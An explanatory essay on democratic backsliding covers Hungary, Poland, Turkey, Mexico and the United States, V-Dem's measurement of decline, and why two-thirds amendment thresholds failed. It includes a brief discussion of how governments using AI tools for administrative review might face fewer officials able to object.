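# What recent democratic backsliding implies about constitutional safeguards when executives can use AI

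## What democratic backsliding is and the order in which power is captured

Democratic backsliding is a sustained decline in how democratic a state is, usually led by its own elected government. Some political scientists call it autocratization, the term preferred by V-Dem, a research institute that scores countries on democracy. Over the past two decades, elected leaders in Hungary, Poland, Turkey, Venezuela, the United States and elsewhere have weakened the courts, legislatures, election authorities and news media that were supposed to limit them, mostly by lawful means. Constitutional safeguards against this have a mixed record. Many depend on what officials are willing to do, and governments have begun to give AI systems some of the work that officials do.

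### Coups, self-coups and slower methods

In a coup, soldiers or other members of the state elite illegally try to oust the sitting executive. In a self-coup, a freely elected leader suspends the constitution and takes power all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, counted five self-coups in the 1990s and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Her definition of backsliding covers any weakening by the state of the institutions that sustain a democracy, so it includes coups. Much of the later work treats coups separately, because the form of backsliding that has become more common looks so different.

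Bermeo calls that form executive aggrandizement. An elected executive stays in office and weakens the checks on executive power one by one, through parliament, a referendum or a constituent assembly. Its defining feature is that each change is made by a vote or by a freely elected official's decree, so the leader can present it as the will of the voters. Unlike a coup, executive aggrandizement usually has no date on which someone plainly broke the constitution, so opponents have no obvious moment to act.

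Bermeo describes how fast the change happens and who makes it, while Scheppele (2018), in *Autocratic Legalism*, describes how leaders use law to make it. A leader with an electoral mandate writes new laws, often including a new constitution, to remove the limits on himself. (The phrase comes from Javier Corrales, who applied it to Hugo Chávez's Venezuela and also included bending old laws to new uses and leaving laws unenforced.) Scheppele's most useful point is that such a leader can borrow rules from established democracies without the safeguards that offset them. American politicians draw district boundaries to favour their own party, but the districts must be nearly equal in population. German districts may differ from the average size by 15 percent, but the seats that parties win from their national lists restore proportionality. A leader who combines American line-drawing with the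 German size allowance, but omits both safeguards, can steal an election while citing a democratic precedent for each rule.

*Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol 2015) examines how incumbents misuse ordinary statutes that most democracies already have. Without amending the constitution, an incumbent can sue journalists for libel, charge opponents with tax evasion or embezzlement, tighten voter registration, or use surveillance powers meant for terrorists against rivals. When critics object to Russia's criminal libel law, Russian officials can answer that Canada, Italy and the United States have such laws too. Varol treats these as practices rather than a type of regime, so some of them can occur in a country with good democratic credentials, and he includes American examples. When leaders instead amend or replace the constitution to make the state less democratic, the legal scholar David Landau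 calls it abusive constitutionalism.

Backsliding is harder than a coup to distinguish from ordinary majority rule, because governments everywhere rewrite electoral laws, reorganise courts and replace senior officials. Scheppele's test is whether democracy remains self-sustaining, meaning that voters can go on choosing, judging and replacing their leaders. For that they need independent courts, neutral election officials, a plural press and a legitimate opposition. On this view, a majority may do much as it likes with taxes or schools, but it may not dismantle the means by which a later majority could remove it. Varol's similar test is whether the changes make it harder for power to pass between parties even when voters have changed their minds. He admits that turnover is an imperfect sign of democracy. A party may stay in office for decades because people like it, and Iran has changed presidents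 fairly often without being a democracy.

### The usual sequence

Leaders who follow this path tend to take the same steps, in roughly the same order.

1. The leader wins a majority and keeps it obedient. Haggard (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, drew on sixteen cases and named control of the legislature as one of three causes, beside polarization and the small size of each step. A captured majority is one that votes as the executive wishes and no longer checks it. The Hungarian constitutional scholar Gábor Attila Tóth, in Tóth and Hinsey (2026), *Rebuilding a Constitutional Democracy*, called his country's parliament under Viktor Orbán an "automatic voting machine".
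2. The majority changes the rules of the highest court: how many judges sit, who appoints them, what cases they hear. This tends to come early because that court could strike down the rest.
3. Loyalists take over the civil service, the prosecution and the regulators, often for terms that outlast the government.
4. The government gains control of most of the press. Scheppele describes the quiet version, in which critical papers lose their advertising and businessmen close to the government then buy them.
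5. The government tilts elections. Bermeo calls this strategic manipulation, and it happens long before polling day: incumbents pack the electoral commission, spend public money on their own campaign, keep rivals off the ballot. They seldom break the law in any obvious way.

Each step makes the next one easier. A friendly court will uphold the executive's appointments, and friendly prosecutors and editors make an unfair election less likely to cause a scandal. It is also hard to rally the public against these steps. Bermeo points out that changes to district boundaries or voter registration seem too arcane to bring crowds into the street, and that when judges and journalists do protest, the government can dismiss them as special interests defending an old order.

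### Hungary, 2010 to 2014

Scheppele treats Hungary as the archetype, and the dates show how fast a government can move when it has the votes.

- 2010: Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats, which was enough to amend the constitution without any other party's consent.
- 18 April 2011: Parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, on the date that the European Parliament (2013) gives in its resolution on Hungary. Two democratic opposition parties had boycotted the whole process, as Szente and Gárdos-Orosz recount in *New Challenges to Constitutional Adjudication in Europe*. In the same year the government added judges to the Constitutional Court.
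- 1 January 2012: The Fundamental Law took effect.
- 16 July and 6 November 2012: The Constitutional Court, and then the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled against the forced early retirement of judges. By lowering the retirement age the government had opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies.
- 11 March 2013: Parliament amended the age limits, which Reding (2013), in *Situation of fundamental rights*, speaking as the EU's justice commissioner, described as an attempt at partial compliance. By about this time, three years after the election, Fidesz also had control of the Constitutional Court.
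- 6 April 2014: Fidesz won again under election rules that it had written. Scheppele's judgement is that those rules let it keep its two-thirds majority on a smaller vote.

The steps overlapped. Scheppele lists the judiciary, the media, the prosecutor's office, the tax authority and the election commission among the early targets, and the Constitutional Court was still ruling against the government two years in. But the court could not move quickly, and nearly eight months passed between its ruling on the judges and even a partial change in the law.

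Appointments had the most lasting effect. Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele argue in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (2012) that Fidesz gave itself the greatest possible freedom while placing its own people in long-term posts from which they could veto what later governments did. Media experts told election observers in March 2014 that they doubted the independence of the public broadcaster, the state news agency and the new Media Council, according to *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections 6 April 2014 Interim Report* (2014) by OSCE/ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. OSCE/ODIHR's final report found that the election was efficiently run and offered a diverse choice of candidates, but that restrictive campaign rules, biased coverage and a blurred line between party and state had given Fidesz an "undue advantage".

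### Poland and Turkey

Poland's Law and Justice party came to power in 2015 without the two-thirds majority needed to rewrite the constitution. Like Orbán, it began with the constitutional court, in a fight over who could appoint its judges, and then used statutes to change the ordinary courts. A law passed in summer 2017 allowed the justice minister, for six months, to dismiss the presidents of lower courts. After large protests, Poland's president vetoed the other two judicial bills before him but signed this one. No comparable protests or vetoes had stopped Orbán. Scheppele, writing while the outcome was still open, thought that Poland's organised opposition and surviving independent media gave it a better chance of recovery than Hungary.

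In Turkey the process took much longer and ran in a different order. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won its first national election in 2002. According to Bermeo, a 2004 change to the penal code exposed journalists to prosecution. The government did not reach the highest court until 2010, when a referendum gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. In 2014 a new law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. The largest change came in April 2017, when voters approved, by 51 percent to 49, amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and gave the president all executive power, including wide power to issue decrees with the force of law. This concentrated power in one person's office, rather than in a party that already ran parliament,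 as in Hungary.

### Erosion or mandate?

People who support these changes do not see them as erosion. They argue that voters gave these leaders power in order to change institutions, and that some of those institutions did not deserve much protection. Bermeo notes that even critics of Erdoğan's early reforms saw them as partly democratizing, because they reduced the power of military and civilian elites with poor democratic records. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters backed Rafael Correa's proposal for a constituent assembly, and 64 percent approved the constitution it wrote. Poverty and inequality fell sharply under him. Each of his three elected predecessors had been forced out of office early, so his wish for a stronger presidency was at least understandable.

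There is also a constitutional argument for letting a Hungarian majority overrule the courts. In Britain, Parliament has the last word over the courts, and few people call Britain an autocracy. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, who is no admirer of these governments, told Gultasli in *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding* that it is a mistake not to take populists' own version of constitutionalism seriously.

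Outside observers also disagreed. In July 2013 the European Parliament voted 370 to 249, with 82 abstentions, to call on Hungary to remedy its breaches of EU values (D&T, *EU Parliament condemns Hungarian government*, 2013). The centre-right European People's Party, to which Fidesz then belonged, rejected the text as beyond Parliament's remit (Agence Europe, *Parliament keeps up pressure on Hungary*). In their preliminary statement on the 2014 election, OSCE observers counted some of the changes to the electoral law as improvements (OSCE, 2014).

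A single change can be ambiguous. Erdoğan and Orbán both enlarged their constitutional courts while giving them many more cases to hear, so an observer could see the new seats as court-packing or as necessary for the workload. Scheppele proposes judging the changes in combination and asking whether later voters could still undo them. That seems the better test, although it requires a prediction, which can be wrong. She expected that voters would be unable to remove such leaders once those leaders had destroyed the constitutional checks, but Orbán lost the April 2026 election after sixteen years in power.

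### Three kinds of safeguard

Some safeguards set a number or a date, such as a two-thirds vote to amend the constitution, a limit of two terms, or a fixed day for the next election. They take little judgement to apply, and anyone can see whether a government has complied. But they offer no further protection once a government reaches the number. Fidesz, for example, met Hungary's two-thirds rule with 68 percent of the seats.

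Other safeguards depend on a person refusing to do what the leader wants. A judge rules against the government, a prosecutor declines a case without evidence, an officer resigns, or an official delays. The Polish president's vetoes in 2017 are an example. A leader can respond by replacing the person, which is why so much of the capture sequence consists of appointments and retirements.

Power is also harder for an executive to capture when it is held by bodies the executive does not appoint. Huq gives the example of American elections, which state and local authorities run. A president who wanted to take over the election system would face what Huq calls "extraordinarily high transaction costs", and could not necessarily use the more direct methods that were available in Hungary and Poland. Such bodies are safe only as long as they stay independent. Vladimir Putin cancelled the election of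 regional governors in Russia and appointed his own, and Orbán moved many functions of local government to central government.

Real institutions combine these. A supermajority rule and the choices of earlier governments may determine who sits on a constitutional court, but the court can protect people only if enough of its judges are willing to rule against those in power.

### The AI-enabled executive

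An AI-enabled executive is a head of government whose administration uses AI for work that officials, analysts, police or soldiers used to do. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) describes recent research on public offices where language models draft and summarise case records and write the routine justifications that accompany decisions. Staff have often adopted these tools on their own initiative, before their organisations had settled on rules for using them.

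Peterson describes a hypothetical leader who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. If people review the cases, he must persuade many officers to read the rules selectively and give consistent reasons, and any of them may object or talk to a journalist. If a language model does the reviewing, it can process the cases in bulk and produce plausible reasons for each, and a few insiders can revise a submission until it passes, which leaves little opportunity for anyone to refuse.

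Peterson grants that insiders can learn what the limits are from standardised procedures of any kind, not just those that use AI, and that the records AI-assisted administration needs can also make open violations easier to catch. In his formal model, the danger comes later, when a new government inherits the procedures and learns which abuses will pass review.

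## How the speed of backsliding is measured

Dates and statutes, like those for Hungary above, show how quickly one government moved. They are less useful for comparing governments, because there is no common scale for weighing a Hungarian retirement law against a Turkish referendum. Most claims about speed therefore rely on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI), a score from 0 to 1 that combines the quality of elections with limits on the executive and is based in large part on experts' judgments.

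### From opinions to estimates

Some of what V-Dem records is plain fact, such as the date of an election or the share of adults who may vote. Whether a court really restrains a president is a matter of judgement, so V-Dem asks people who know the country. According to *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), V-Dem aims to have at least five experts answer each question of this kind for each country and year. About 85 percent of the experts are academics, and normally at least three of the five are nationals or permanent residents of the country they rate. V-Dem turns away people with close ties to parties or senior officials. It keeps all the experts' names secret, partly because some of them would be in danger if named and partly because governments have reasons to try to influence the ratings.

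Each expert picks a point on a short ordered scale and rates their confidence in it from 1 to 100. Some experts are stricter than others, so two experts can rate the same court differently even if they see it the same way. To correct for this, V-Dem has some experts rate a second country and asks experts to score invented cases. A statistical model uses the overlapping ratings to estimate how strict each expert is, then combines all the ratings into one estimate with a margin of uncertainty. V-Dem carries that margin through to the final indices, where it reports 68 percent intervals, which are narrower than the 95 percent intervals many readers will expect.

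### The formula

The LDI has two ingredients. The electoral index, E, covers five things: whether voters choose the officials who govern, whether elections are clean, who may vote, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The liberal component, L, is the average of three others: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. Both run from 0 to 1, and V-Dem combines them like this:

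LDI = 0.25·E^1.585 + 0.25·L + 0.5·E^1.585·L

The first two terms let a country make up for weakness in one ingredient with strength in the other. The third multiplies the two, so it is large only when both are large. V-Dem gives adding and multiplying equal weight because it found good arguments for each. It chose the exponent of 1.585 so that a country with an electoral index of 0.5 and perfect liberal institutions would score 0.5 overall. Raising 0.5 to that power gives one third, and the three terms add up to 0.5.

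The table applies the formula to a hypothetical country. In the second row, the checks on its executive weaken while its elections stay the same. In the third, its electoral index falls by the same amount while the checks stay the same.

| | E | L | 0.25·E^1.585 | 0.25·L | 0.5·E^1.585·L | LDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.193 | 0.225 | 0.348 | 0.77 |
| Checks weaken | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.193 | 0.150 | 0.232 | 0.58 |
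| Electoral index falls | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.097 | 0.225 | 0.174 | 0.50 |

So a country can lose about a quarter of its score without any change in how it votes. But the weakening of a single institution can't cause a loss that large. If only legislative constraints on the executive fell, from 0.90 to 0.60, L would drop by 0.10 and the LDI by about 0.06.

The name "electoral index" is a little misleading, because freedom of expression and freedom of association carry half the weight in the part of E that adds up its components. A government can therefore lower E by closing newspapers, even if it doesn't interfere with voting.

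### When a decline counts as an episode

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) to distinguish declines in a country's score from yearly fluctuations. A possible episode of autocratization begins when the score falls by more than 0.01 in a year, but it counts only if the falls add up to more than 0.1 within several years. An episode closes when the score reverses or stays level for several years, and V-Dem then backdates its end to when the decline stopped. Comoros, for example, left the list of autocratizing countries only in the 2026 edition, although its episode had ended in 2020.

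The ERT method applies these thresholds to the electoral index, although the report then displays the LDI. A government could therefore, in principle, capture its courts and parliament without starting an episode, provided it left elections, associations and the press alone. But governments that autocratize nearly always target the press too.

The most recent counts are provisional because an episode takes time to reach the 0.1 threshold. Croatia, for example, first appeared on the list in 2026, though V-Dem now dates its decline from 2012. Nord and colleagues expect that the 2025 figure may rise for the same reason.

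### What the 2026 report found

At the end of 2025, 44 countries were autocratizing, down from a record of 50 in 2021. Ten countries had joined the list since the previous edition and eleven had left. A country can leave the list without becoming more democratic. Russia and Türkiye are no longer on it because their governments finished autocratizing and their scores settled at a low level.

Of the 44, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies by V-Dem's classification. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to autocratize is more likely to break down than to survive. The counts are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the list includes only episodes still under way. It leaves out countries such as Brazil and Poland, which turned round in time, and countries such as Türkiye, where democracy broke down and the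 episode ended. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only in the last two editions, so their outcomes are not yet known. Estimating the risk of breakdown properly would require following every episode from its start.

The American result drew most of the attention. The table compares it with four other large declines that did not follow a recent period of democratization. Each yearly average is the total decline divided by the number of years.

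| Country | Last year before the decline | Fall in LDI by 2025 | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2009 | 0.451 | 0.03 |
| Serbia | 2009 | 0.313 | 0.02 |
| India | 2008 | 0.309 | 0.02 |
| United States | 2023 | 0.218 | 0.11 |
| Mexico | 2019 | 0.207 | 0.03 |

Averaging over a whole episode makes older cases look slower, because a government that did most of its damage early has its later years counted too. A fairer measure is how long each leader took to do the same amount of damage. In an interview quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, put this at about four years for Orbán, eight for Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, about ten for Erdoğan and for Narendra Modi in India, and one for Donald Trump. Nord and colleagues add that V-Dem has recorded only six one-year falls since 2000 that were larger than the one under Trump.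 Five followed military coups, and the sixth came with the self-coup in Tunisia.

Two details in the report qualify this. First, V-Dem measures the American episode from 2023, which under its convention means that the first decline came in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The total of 0.218 therefore covers two years, though V-Dem clearly regards 2025 as the year that mattered. Second, although V-Dem now classifies the United States as an electoral rather than a liberal democracy, it adds a mark showing that, given the uncertainty, the country could still belong in the higher category.

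Legislative constraints lost a third of their value in 2025 and reached their lowest point in over a century, but the arithmetic above suggests that this explains only part of the fall. Nord and colleagues also report steep losses in civil rights, equality before the law and freedom of expression. For the United States to be on the list under the ERT rule, its electoral index must also have dropped by more than 0.1. Since the report finds elections themselves largely unaffected, most of that drop presumably came from expression and the media.

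The LDI measures how far a country has fallen, but not how hard the fall will be to undo. Some falls in legislative constraints could be easier to reverse than others. Verfassungsblog describes both chambers of Congress as following the party line. Such a Congress could start checking the president again as soon as the other party won a chamber. In Hungary, Fidesz's long-term appointees would outlast an election. Experts might still give the two situations similar scores in the year they happen, because they rate how much the executive is constrained at the time.

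### Scores that wait for an election

V-Dem's experts rate the conduct of an election as of the day it takes place, and they answer those questions only for years in which the country voted. The last US national election before the 2026 report was in November 2024, under the previous administration, so when Nord and colleagues write that the electoral side of American democracy is stable "for now", they are partly describing conditions in 2024.

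Voting rules can change between elections. According to Verfassungsblog, a bill that would require documentary proof of citizenship to register to vote passed the House of Representatives in April 2025 and reached debate in the Senate in March 2026. These indicators can't reflect any effect of such changes on the fairness of a national vote until there is a vote to rate, in the midterms of November 2026.

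This delay affects the measured speed as well as the level. Suppose that the hypothetical country above, with its checks already down to 0.60, held an election that lowered its electoral index from 0.85 to 0.75. Its LDI would fall by another 0.08 that year, even if officials had spent three years preparing to make the election less fair. The same delay can hide an improvement. Anyone comparing countries year by year should check where each was in its electoral cycle.

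### Are the experts too pessimistic?

Andrew Little and Anne Meng made the best-known case against measures based on expert ratings, such as V-Dem's, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked at things that can be counted without expert judgment, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might be rating their own countries lower because they had read about a global crisis of democracy. V-Dem would then combine the lower ratings and report a global crisis, reinforcing the experts' impression.

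V-Dem's researchers replied that countable facts also have errors and biases, which may be worse than the biases of experts when measuring something as complicated as democracy. Executive aggrandizement partly supports their reply, because it can go on for years without changing the countable facts. But Little and Meng's choice of indicator is also reasonable. V-Dem had classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, yet Orbán lost the April 2026 election. His loss is consistent with the classification, because electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections.

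Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested the pessimism claim in an experiment, reported in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, after publishing their analysis plan. They added a short survey to V-Dem's 2024 coding round, and 334 experts completed it. Of these, 88 percent thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country, but either view could have influenced the other.

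To test whether thinking about global democracy causes experts to rate their own country differently, the researchers randomized the order of the questions. About half the experts considered global democracy before rating the trend in their own country, and the rest rated their own country first. On a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial increase), the average rating was 0.35 among experts who began with their own country and 0.31 among those who began with the world. The second average is 0.04 lower, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

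The survey also asked experts to rate the trend in restaurant quality in their country, which has no obvious connection to democracy. The order of the questions did affect these ratings. They averaged 0.71 among experts who had not yet thought about the world and 0.63 among those who had, a difference of 0.08 with an interval from 0.02 to 0.14. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that pessimism affects experts' ratings of other subjects but not of the subject they know best.

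That reading goes further than the data support. The effect on restaurants was statistically significant and the effect on democracy was not, but when the researchers compared the two directly, the difference between them was not significant. The democracy result is compatible with an effect as large as the one on restaurants. The researchers calculated that the survey had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05. The prompt was also mild, since experts who already believed in a global decline learned nothing new from being asked about it.

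The test also raises questions about who took part and who ran it. Only about 20 percent of eligible experts opted in, although they did not differ detectably from the rest in their earlier liberal democracy scores or in whether their country was backsliding. V-Dem's methodology document lists five of the six researchers as authors or collaborators. But the researchers consulted both Little and Meng, and Little helped them choose the indicators most likely to show the bias.

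Their other evidence is more useful for judging how much the dispute matters. They compared experts' views with the same experts' ratings for 2012 and 2023. Views of the global trend were associated with small differences in the ratings, and views of the expert's own country with larger ones. They then simulated two panels, one as pessimistic as the real experts and one optimistic to the same degree. On a scale from −1 to 1, the pessimistic panel produced a typical change of −0.03 in the liberal democracy indicators, and the optimistic panel a change of 0.04.

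A gap of that size could not produce Hungary's fall of 0.451 or the American fall of 0.218. It matters more relative to the average decline worldwide. Counting every country equally, Nord and colleagues put the drop in the LDI at 10 percent from a peak of 0.41 in 2012, or about 0.04. The comparison is rough, because the units differ somewhat and the simulation rests on correlations, but it suggests that Little and Meng's doubts weaken claims about a small average decline worldwide much more than claims about steep falls in particular countries.

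The experiment did not test whether experts overreact to dramatic news from the country they are rating, which seems the more pressing worry about a single year's score for the United States. Nord and colleagues find that academic freedom, among other things, has deteriorated there. Most of V-Dem's experts are academics, so many of those rating the country are judging how the government treats their own profession. They may be both better informed about this and angrier than anyone else.

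### Other yardsticks

Two other well-known measures provide only a partial check on V-Dem's scores. Freedom House, an American organisation, scores political rights and civil liberties using analysts and outside advisers. Bright Line Watch surveys political scientists at American universities about democracy in the United States. If either measure changes along with V-Dem's, V-Dem's formula is unlikely to be the cause. But a mood shared among political scientists could lower all three scores, so a fall in all three is weaker evidence than it would be if the measurements were independent.

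Coppedge and colleagues tried several other ways of combining the components of the electoral index, and the results correlated with the official version at 0.94 to 0.99, so the formula is not the weak point. The main difference was in the average score, which was lower in versions that multiply more. The ranking of countries is therefore more robust than any particular number, including the thresholds in the ERT method.

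The way analysts average countries makes a bigger difference to claims about global democracy. If every country counts equally, the level of democracy in 2025 was back to that of 1995. If countries are weighted by population, it was back to that of 1978, 30 percent below its peak. Nord and colleagues prefer population weighting because democracy concerns people and not territories. This is reasonable, but it lets India and the United States dominate the trend.

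### Looking for AI in the scores

V-Dem deliberately leaves the causes of democracy out of its indices. Coppedge and colleagues give economic development and political culture as examples of things that may affect a regime without being part of what makes it democratic. Government use of AI is another possible cause. To test its effect, researchers would need to compare the scores with a separate record of which agencies used AI, for what work and from what date.

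Backsliding does not require modern AI. Autocratizing countries have outnumbered democratizing ones since 2012, and their number peaked in 2021, the year before ChatGPT brought language models to the general public. Hungary had already gone from liberal democracy to electoral autocracy by 2018. The American score fell while officials were adopting AI tools, but so much else changed in Washington in 2025 that one country's score for one year cannot isolate the tools' effect.

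If AI did make it easier to turn an agency against the government's opponents, as in Peterson's hypothetical, the damage would probably show first in V-Dem's indicator for rigorous and impartial public administration, which has worsened in 21 of the 44 autocratizing countries. Experts would lower that rating only if they knew what the agency was doing, which they usually learn from officials who object, journalists or court cases. With fewer officials in a position to object, the damage might go on for some time before the rating fell.

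## Why two-thirds majorities failed to protect constitutions

Most constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws, usually because amendments need a supermajority, most often two-thirds of the legislature. One party rarely holds that many seats, so a government that wants to change the constitution should need support from some of its rivals. A two-thirds vote is therefore supposed to show broad agreement in the country. But the threshold is a share of seats, and the electoral law determines how many seats a party gets for its votes.

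### Manufactured supermajorities

A party or coalition has a manufactured supermajority when the electoral rules turn its share of votes into a much larger share of seats, enough to amend the constitution. The table shows each winner's share of seats divided by its share of votes, using rounded figures.

| Election | Winner | Votes (%) | Seats (%) | Seats ÷ votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India 1971 | Congress | 44 | 68 | 1.55 |
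| South Africa 2004 | African National Congress | 70 | 70 | 1.00 |
| Hungary 2010 | Fidesz | 53 | 68 | 1.28 |
| Hungary 2014 | Fidesz | 45 | 67 | 1.49 |
| Hungary 2022 | Fidesz | 54 | 68 | 1.26 |
| Mexico 2024 (deputies) | Morena and allies | 54 | 73 | 1.35 |
| Hungary 2026 | Tisza | 54 | 71 | 1.31 |

South Africa, which allocates seats in proportion to votes, was the only one of these countries where two-thirds of the seats represented two-thirds of the voters. For the others, dividing two-thirds by the ratio of a party's seat share to its vote share gives a rough estimate of the vote it needed to win two-thirds of the seats. In Hungary, that was about 52 percent in 2010 and 45 percent in 2014.

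Fidesz won 68 percent of the seats in 2010 under rules it had not written. Single-seat districts elected 176 of the 386 members, and a party with a moderate lead nearly everywhere could take almost all of them, as Fidesz did by winning 173. Its own law, which applied from 2014, cut parliament to 199 seats, filled 106 of them from districts and abolished the second round, in which opposition voters could have united behind one candidate. The law also credited each district winner's surplus votes to that party's national list. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, blames this "victor's compensation" for the lopsided results of both 2022 and 2026.

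In 2014 these rules gave Fidesz 133 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. It lost that majority at a by-election in early 2015, and in November 2016 its amendment against the resettlement of migrants failed by two votes because opposition parties withheld their support. So the threshold restrained Fidesz while it was short of seats. Fidesz regained its two-thirds majority in the 2018 election and passed a similar amendment within months.

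Mexico's constitution guards against this kind of result by barring any party from holding a share of deputies more than eight percentage points above its share of the vote. But the electoral authorities apply that limit to each party separately, and Morena, the party of Andrés Manuel López Obrador and his successor Claudia Sheinbaum, ran in alliance with two smaller parties. Together, the three parties' share of deputies was 19 points above their share of the vote.

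### Abusive constitutionalism

A party with a manufactured supermajority has the votes it needs for what Landau calls abusive constitutionalism. The resulting regimes still hold elections, which opposition parties can contest and occasionally win, so outside monitors who look mainly at elections may miss what has happened. Landau's term covers replacing a constitution as well as amending it. Replacement is harder to guard against because rules about amendments give little protection against a government that discards the whole document. Venezuela's old constitution had no provision for a constituent assembly, but in 1999 the Supreme Court let Hugo Chávez ask voters whether they wanted one, and his supporters then won more than nine-tenths of its seats.

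In 1995 a coalition of Socialists and liberals amended Hungary's constitution to require a four-fifths vote of parliament to settle the procedure for drafting a new constitution. The coalition held 72 percent of the seats, so it could not meet that threshold alone. But a two-thirds majority could still repeal the rule. Fidesz repealed it in July 2010 and adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, nine months later without the vote of any opposition party.

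Fidesz then used the two-thirds requirement to bind its successors. The Fundamental Law reserves a long list of subjects for cardinal laws, which parliament can pass or change only with two-thirds of the members present. Hungary had laws of this kind before 2010, mostly on institutions and rights. Fidesz extended them to matters on which parties normally compete, including family policy and the basic rules on taxes and pensions. Fidesz had the votes to pass such laws in 2011, but the requirement would have seriously constrained almost any later government. One with 55 percent of the seats, for example, would have had to govern within Fidesz's policies on these subjects.

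Mexico's judicial amendment of September 2024 is a more disputed case. It replaced the appointment of judges with popular election at every level and cut the Supreme Court from eleven members to nine. López Obrador's alliance had a two-thirds majority in the Chamber of Deputies but was three seats short of one in the Senate. Two opposition senators had changed sides by the end of August, and a third provided the last vote needed. The amendment also needed approval from a majority of the state legislatures, most of which Morena controlled, and got it within about a day.

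Defenders of Mexico's judicial amendment argue that the courts were corrupt and closed to outsiders, and that the governing alliance had campaigned openly on the change, whereas Fidesz did not campaign on a new constitution in 2010. Both points are fair. But the amendment ended the terms of the judges who were restraining the government, and it gave the alliance a large say in who could replace them, through two of the three committees that screened candidates. Only about 13 percent of voters took part in the first judicial election, in June 2025, so a well-organised party could have greatly influenced the result.

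### Repairs and how they fail

An obvious improvement on the four-fifths rule is to require the same majority to change the rule itself. In South Africa, parliament needs 75 percent of the National Assembly to change the constitution's founding values, and 75 percent to change that requirement. Fidesz could not have got round such a clause with its 68 percent. But Morena's alliance came close to 75 percent in 2024. A captured court can also rule that a new way of appointing judges is a technical change that doesn't affect the founding values and so needs only the lower threshold.

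Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands protect their constitutions through delay, by requiring two successive parliaments to approve a change, with an election in between. Under that rule Fidesz could not have enlarged the Constitutional Court or changed how parliament nominated its judges until after the 2014 election, and those delays might have mattered a good deal. But Hungary's electoral system was in an ordinary statute, which could be changed by a two-thirds vote without a second parliament's approval. Fidesz could still have rewritten that statute, won 67 percent of the seats on 45 percent of the vote, and approved the constitutional changes a second time.

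A referendum moves the final decision from parliament to voters, who sometimes refuse, as Venezuelans narrowly refused Chávez's package of amendments in 2007. But a referendum usually requires only half of those voting, which is a weaker test of agreement than two-thirds of a fairly elected parliament. Turkish voters approved a presidential system with 51 percent in 2017, during a state of emergency and after a campaign in which the government dominated the broadcast media. A vote is poor evidence of agreement if people have heard only one side. The government also chooses the wording and can combine popular changes with one that most voters would reject on its own.

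Some constitutions forbid amendments to certain principles. Germany's Basic Law bars any change that would affect human dignity, democracy or the division of the country into states. Brazil's constitution protects the separation of powers and regular elections by secret ballot. Such clauses are good at stopping leaders from openly abolishing these principles, but modern leaders rarely try to. Turkey's constitution has an unamendable article that describes the republic as democratic and governed by the rule of law. The 2017 amendments left its wording unchanged while moving all executive power to the president. The Constitutional Court, most of whose judges the president by then appointed, was left to decide whether the amendments contradicted the article.

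In India, judges themselves created a limit on parliament's power to amend the constitution. Indira Gandhi's Congress party had won a two-thirds majority in 1971 with 44 percent of the vote and used that majority to restrict judicial review. In April 1973, in *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala*, the Supreme Court held by seven votes to six that parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its basic structure. Within days, Gandhi's government appointed one of the dissenters as chief justice. The three more senior judges it passed over, all of whom had been in the majority, resigned.

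The doctrine nevertheless survived. During the Emergency of 1975, when Gandhi ruled by decree and jailed her opponents, the court used it to strike down an amendment that put her election beyond judicial review. The new chief justice then assembled thirteen judges to reconsider the doctrine, but dissolved the panel after two days. In 1980 the court also struck down a 1976 amendment that declared parliament's amending power unlimited. But the doctrine is not a very reassuring safeguard, because the court had adopted it by a majority of one, and in 1976 the same court refused to hear people whom the government had detained without trial.

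In November 2024, seven of the eleven justices on Mexico's Supreme Court were ready to strike down parts of the judicial amendment, one short of the eight needed. Days earlier, Congress had added a clause to the constitution that barred legal challenges to amendments. Fidesz had done much the same in Hungary in 2013, when it limited the Constitutional Court to checking whether parliament had followed the right procedure in passing an amendment.

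### Hungary's constitutional changes of 2026

That limit was still in force when Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Scheppele's *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) explains that 71 percent of the seats gave Magyar the formal power to do anything he wanted, but that Fidesz appointees still held many posts from which they could obstruct him. These appointees included Tamás Sulyok, whom parliament had elected president in 2024, and Péter Polt, the president of the Constitutional Court. Magyar wanted both to resign, but neither did.

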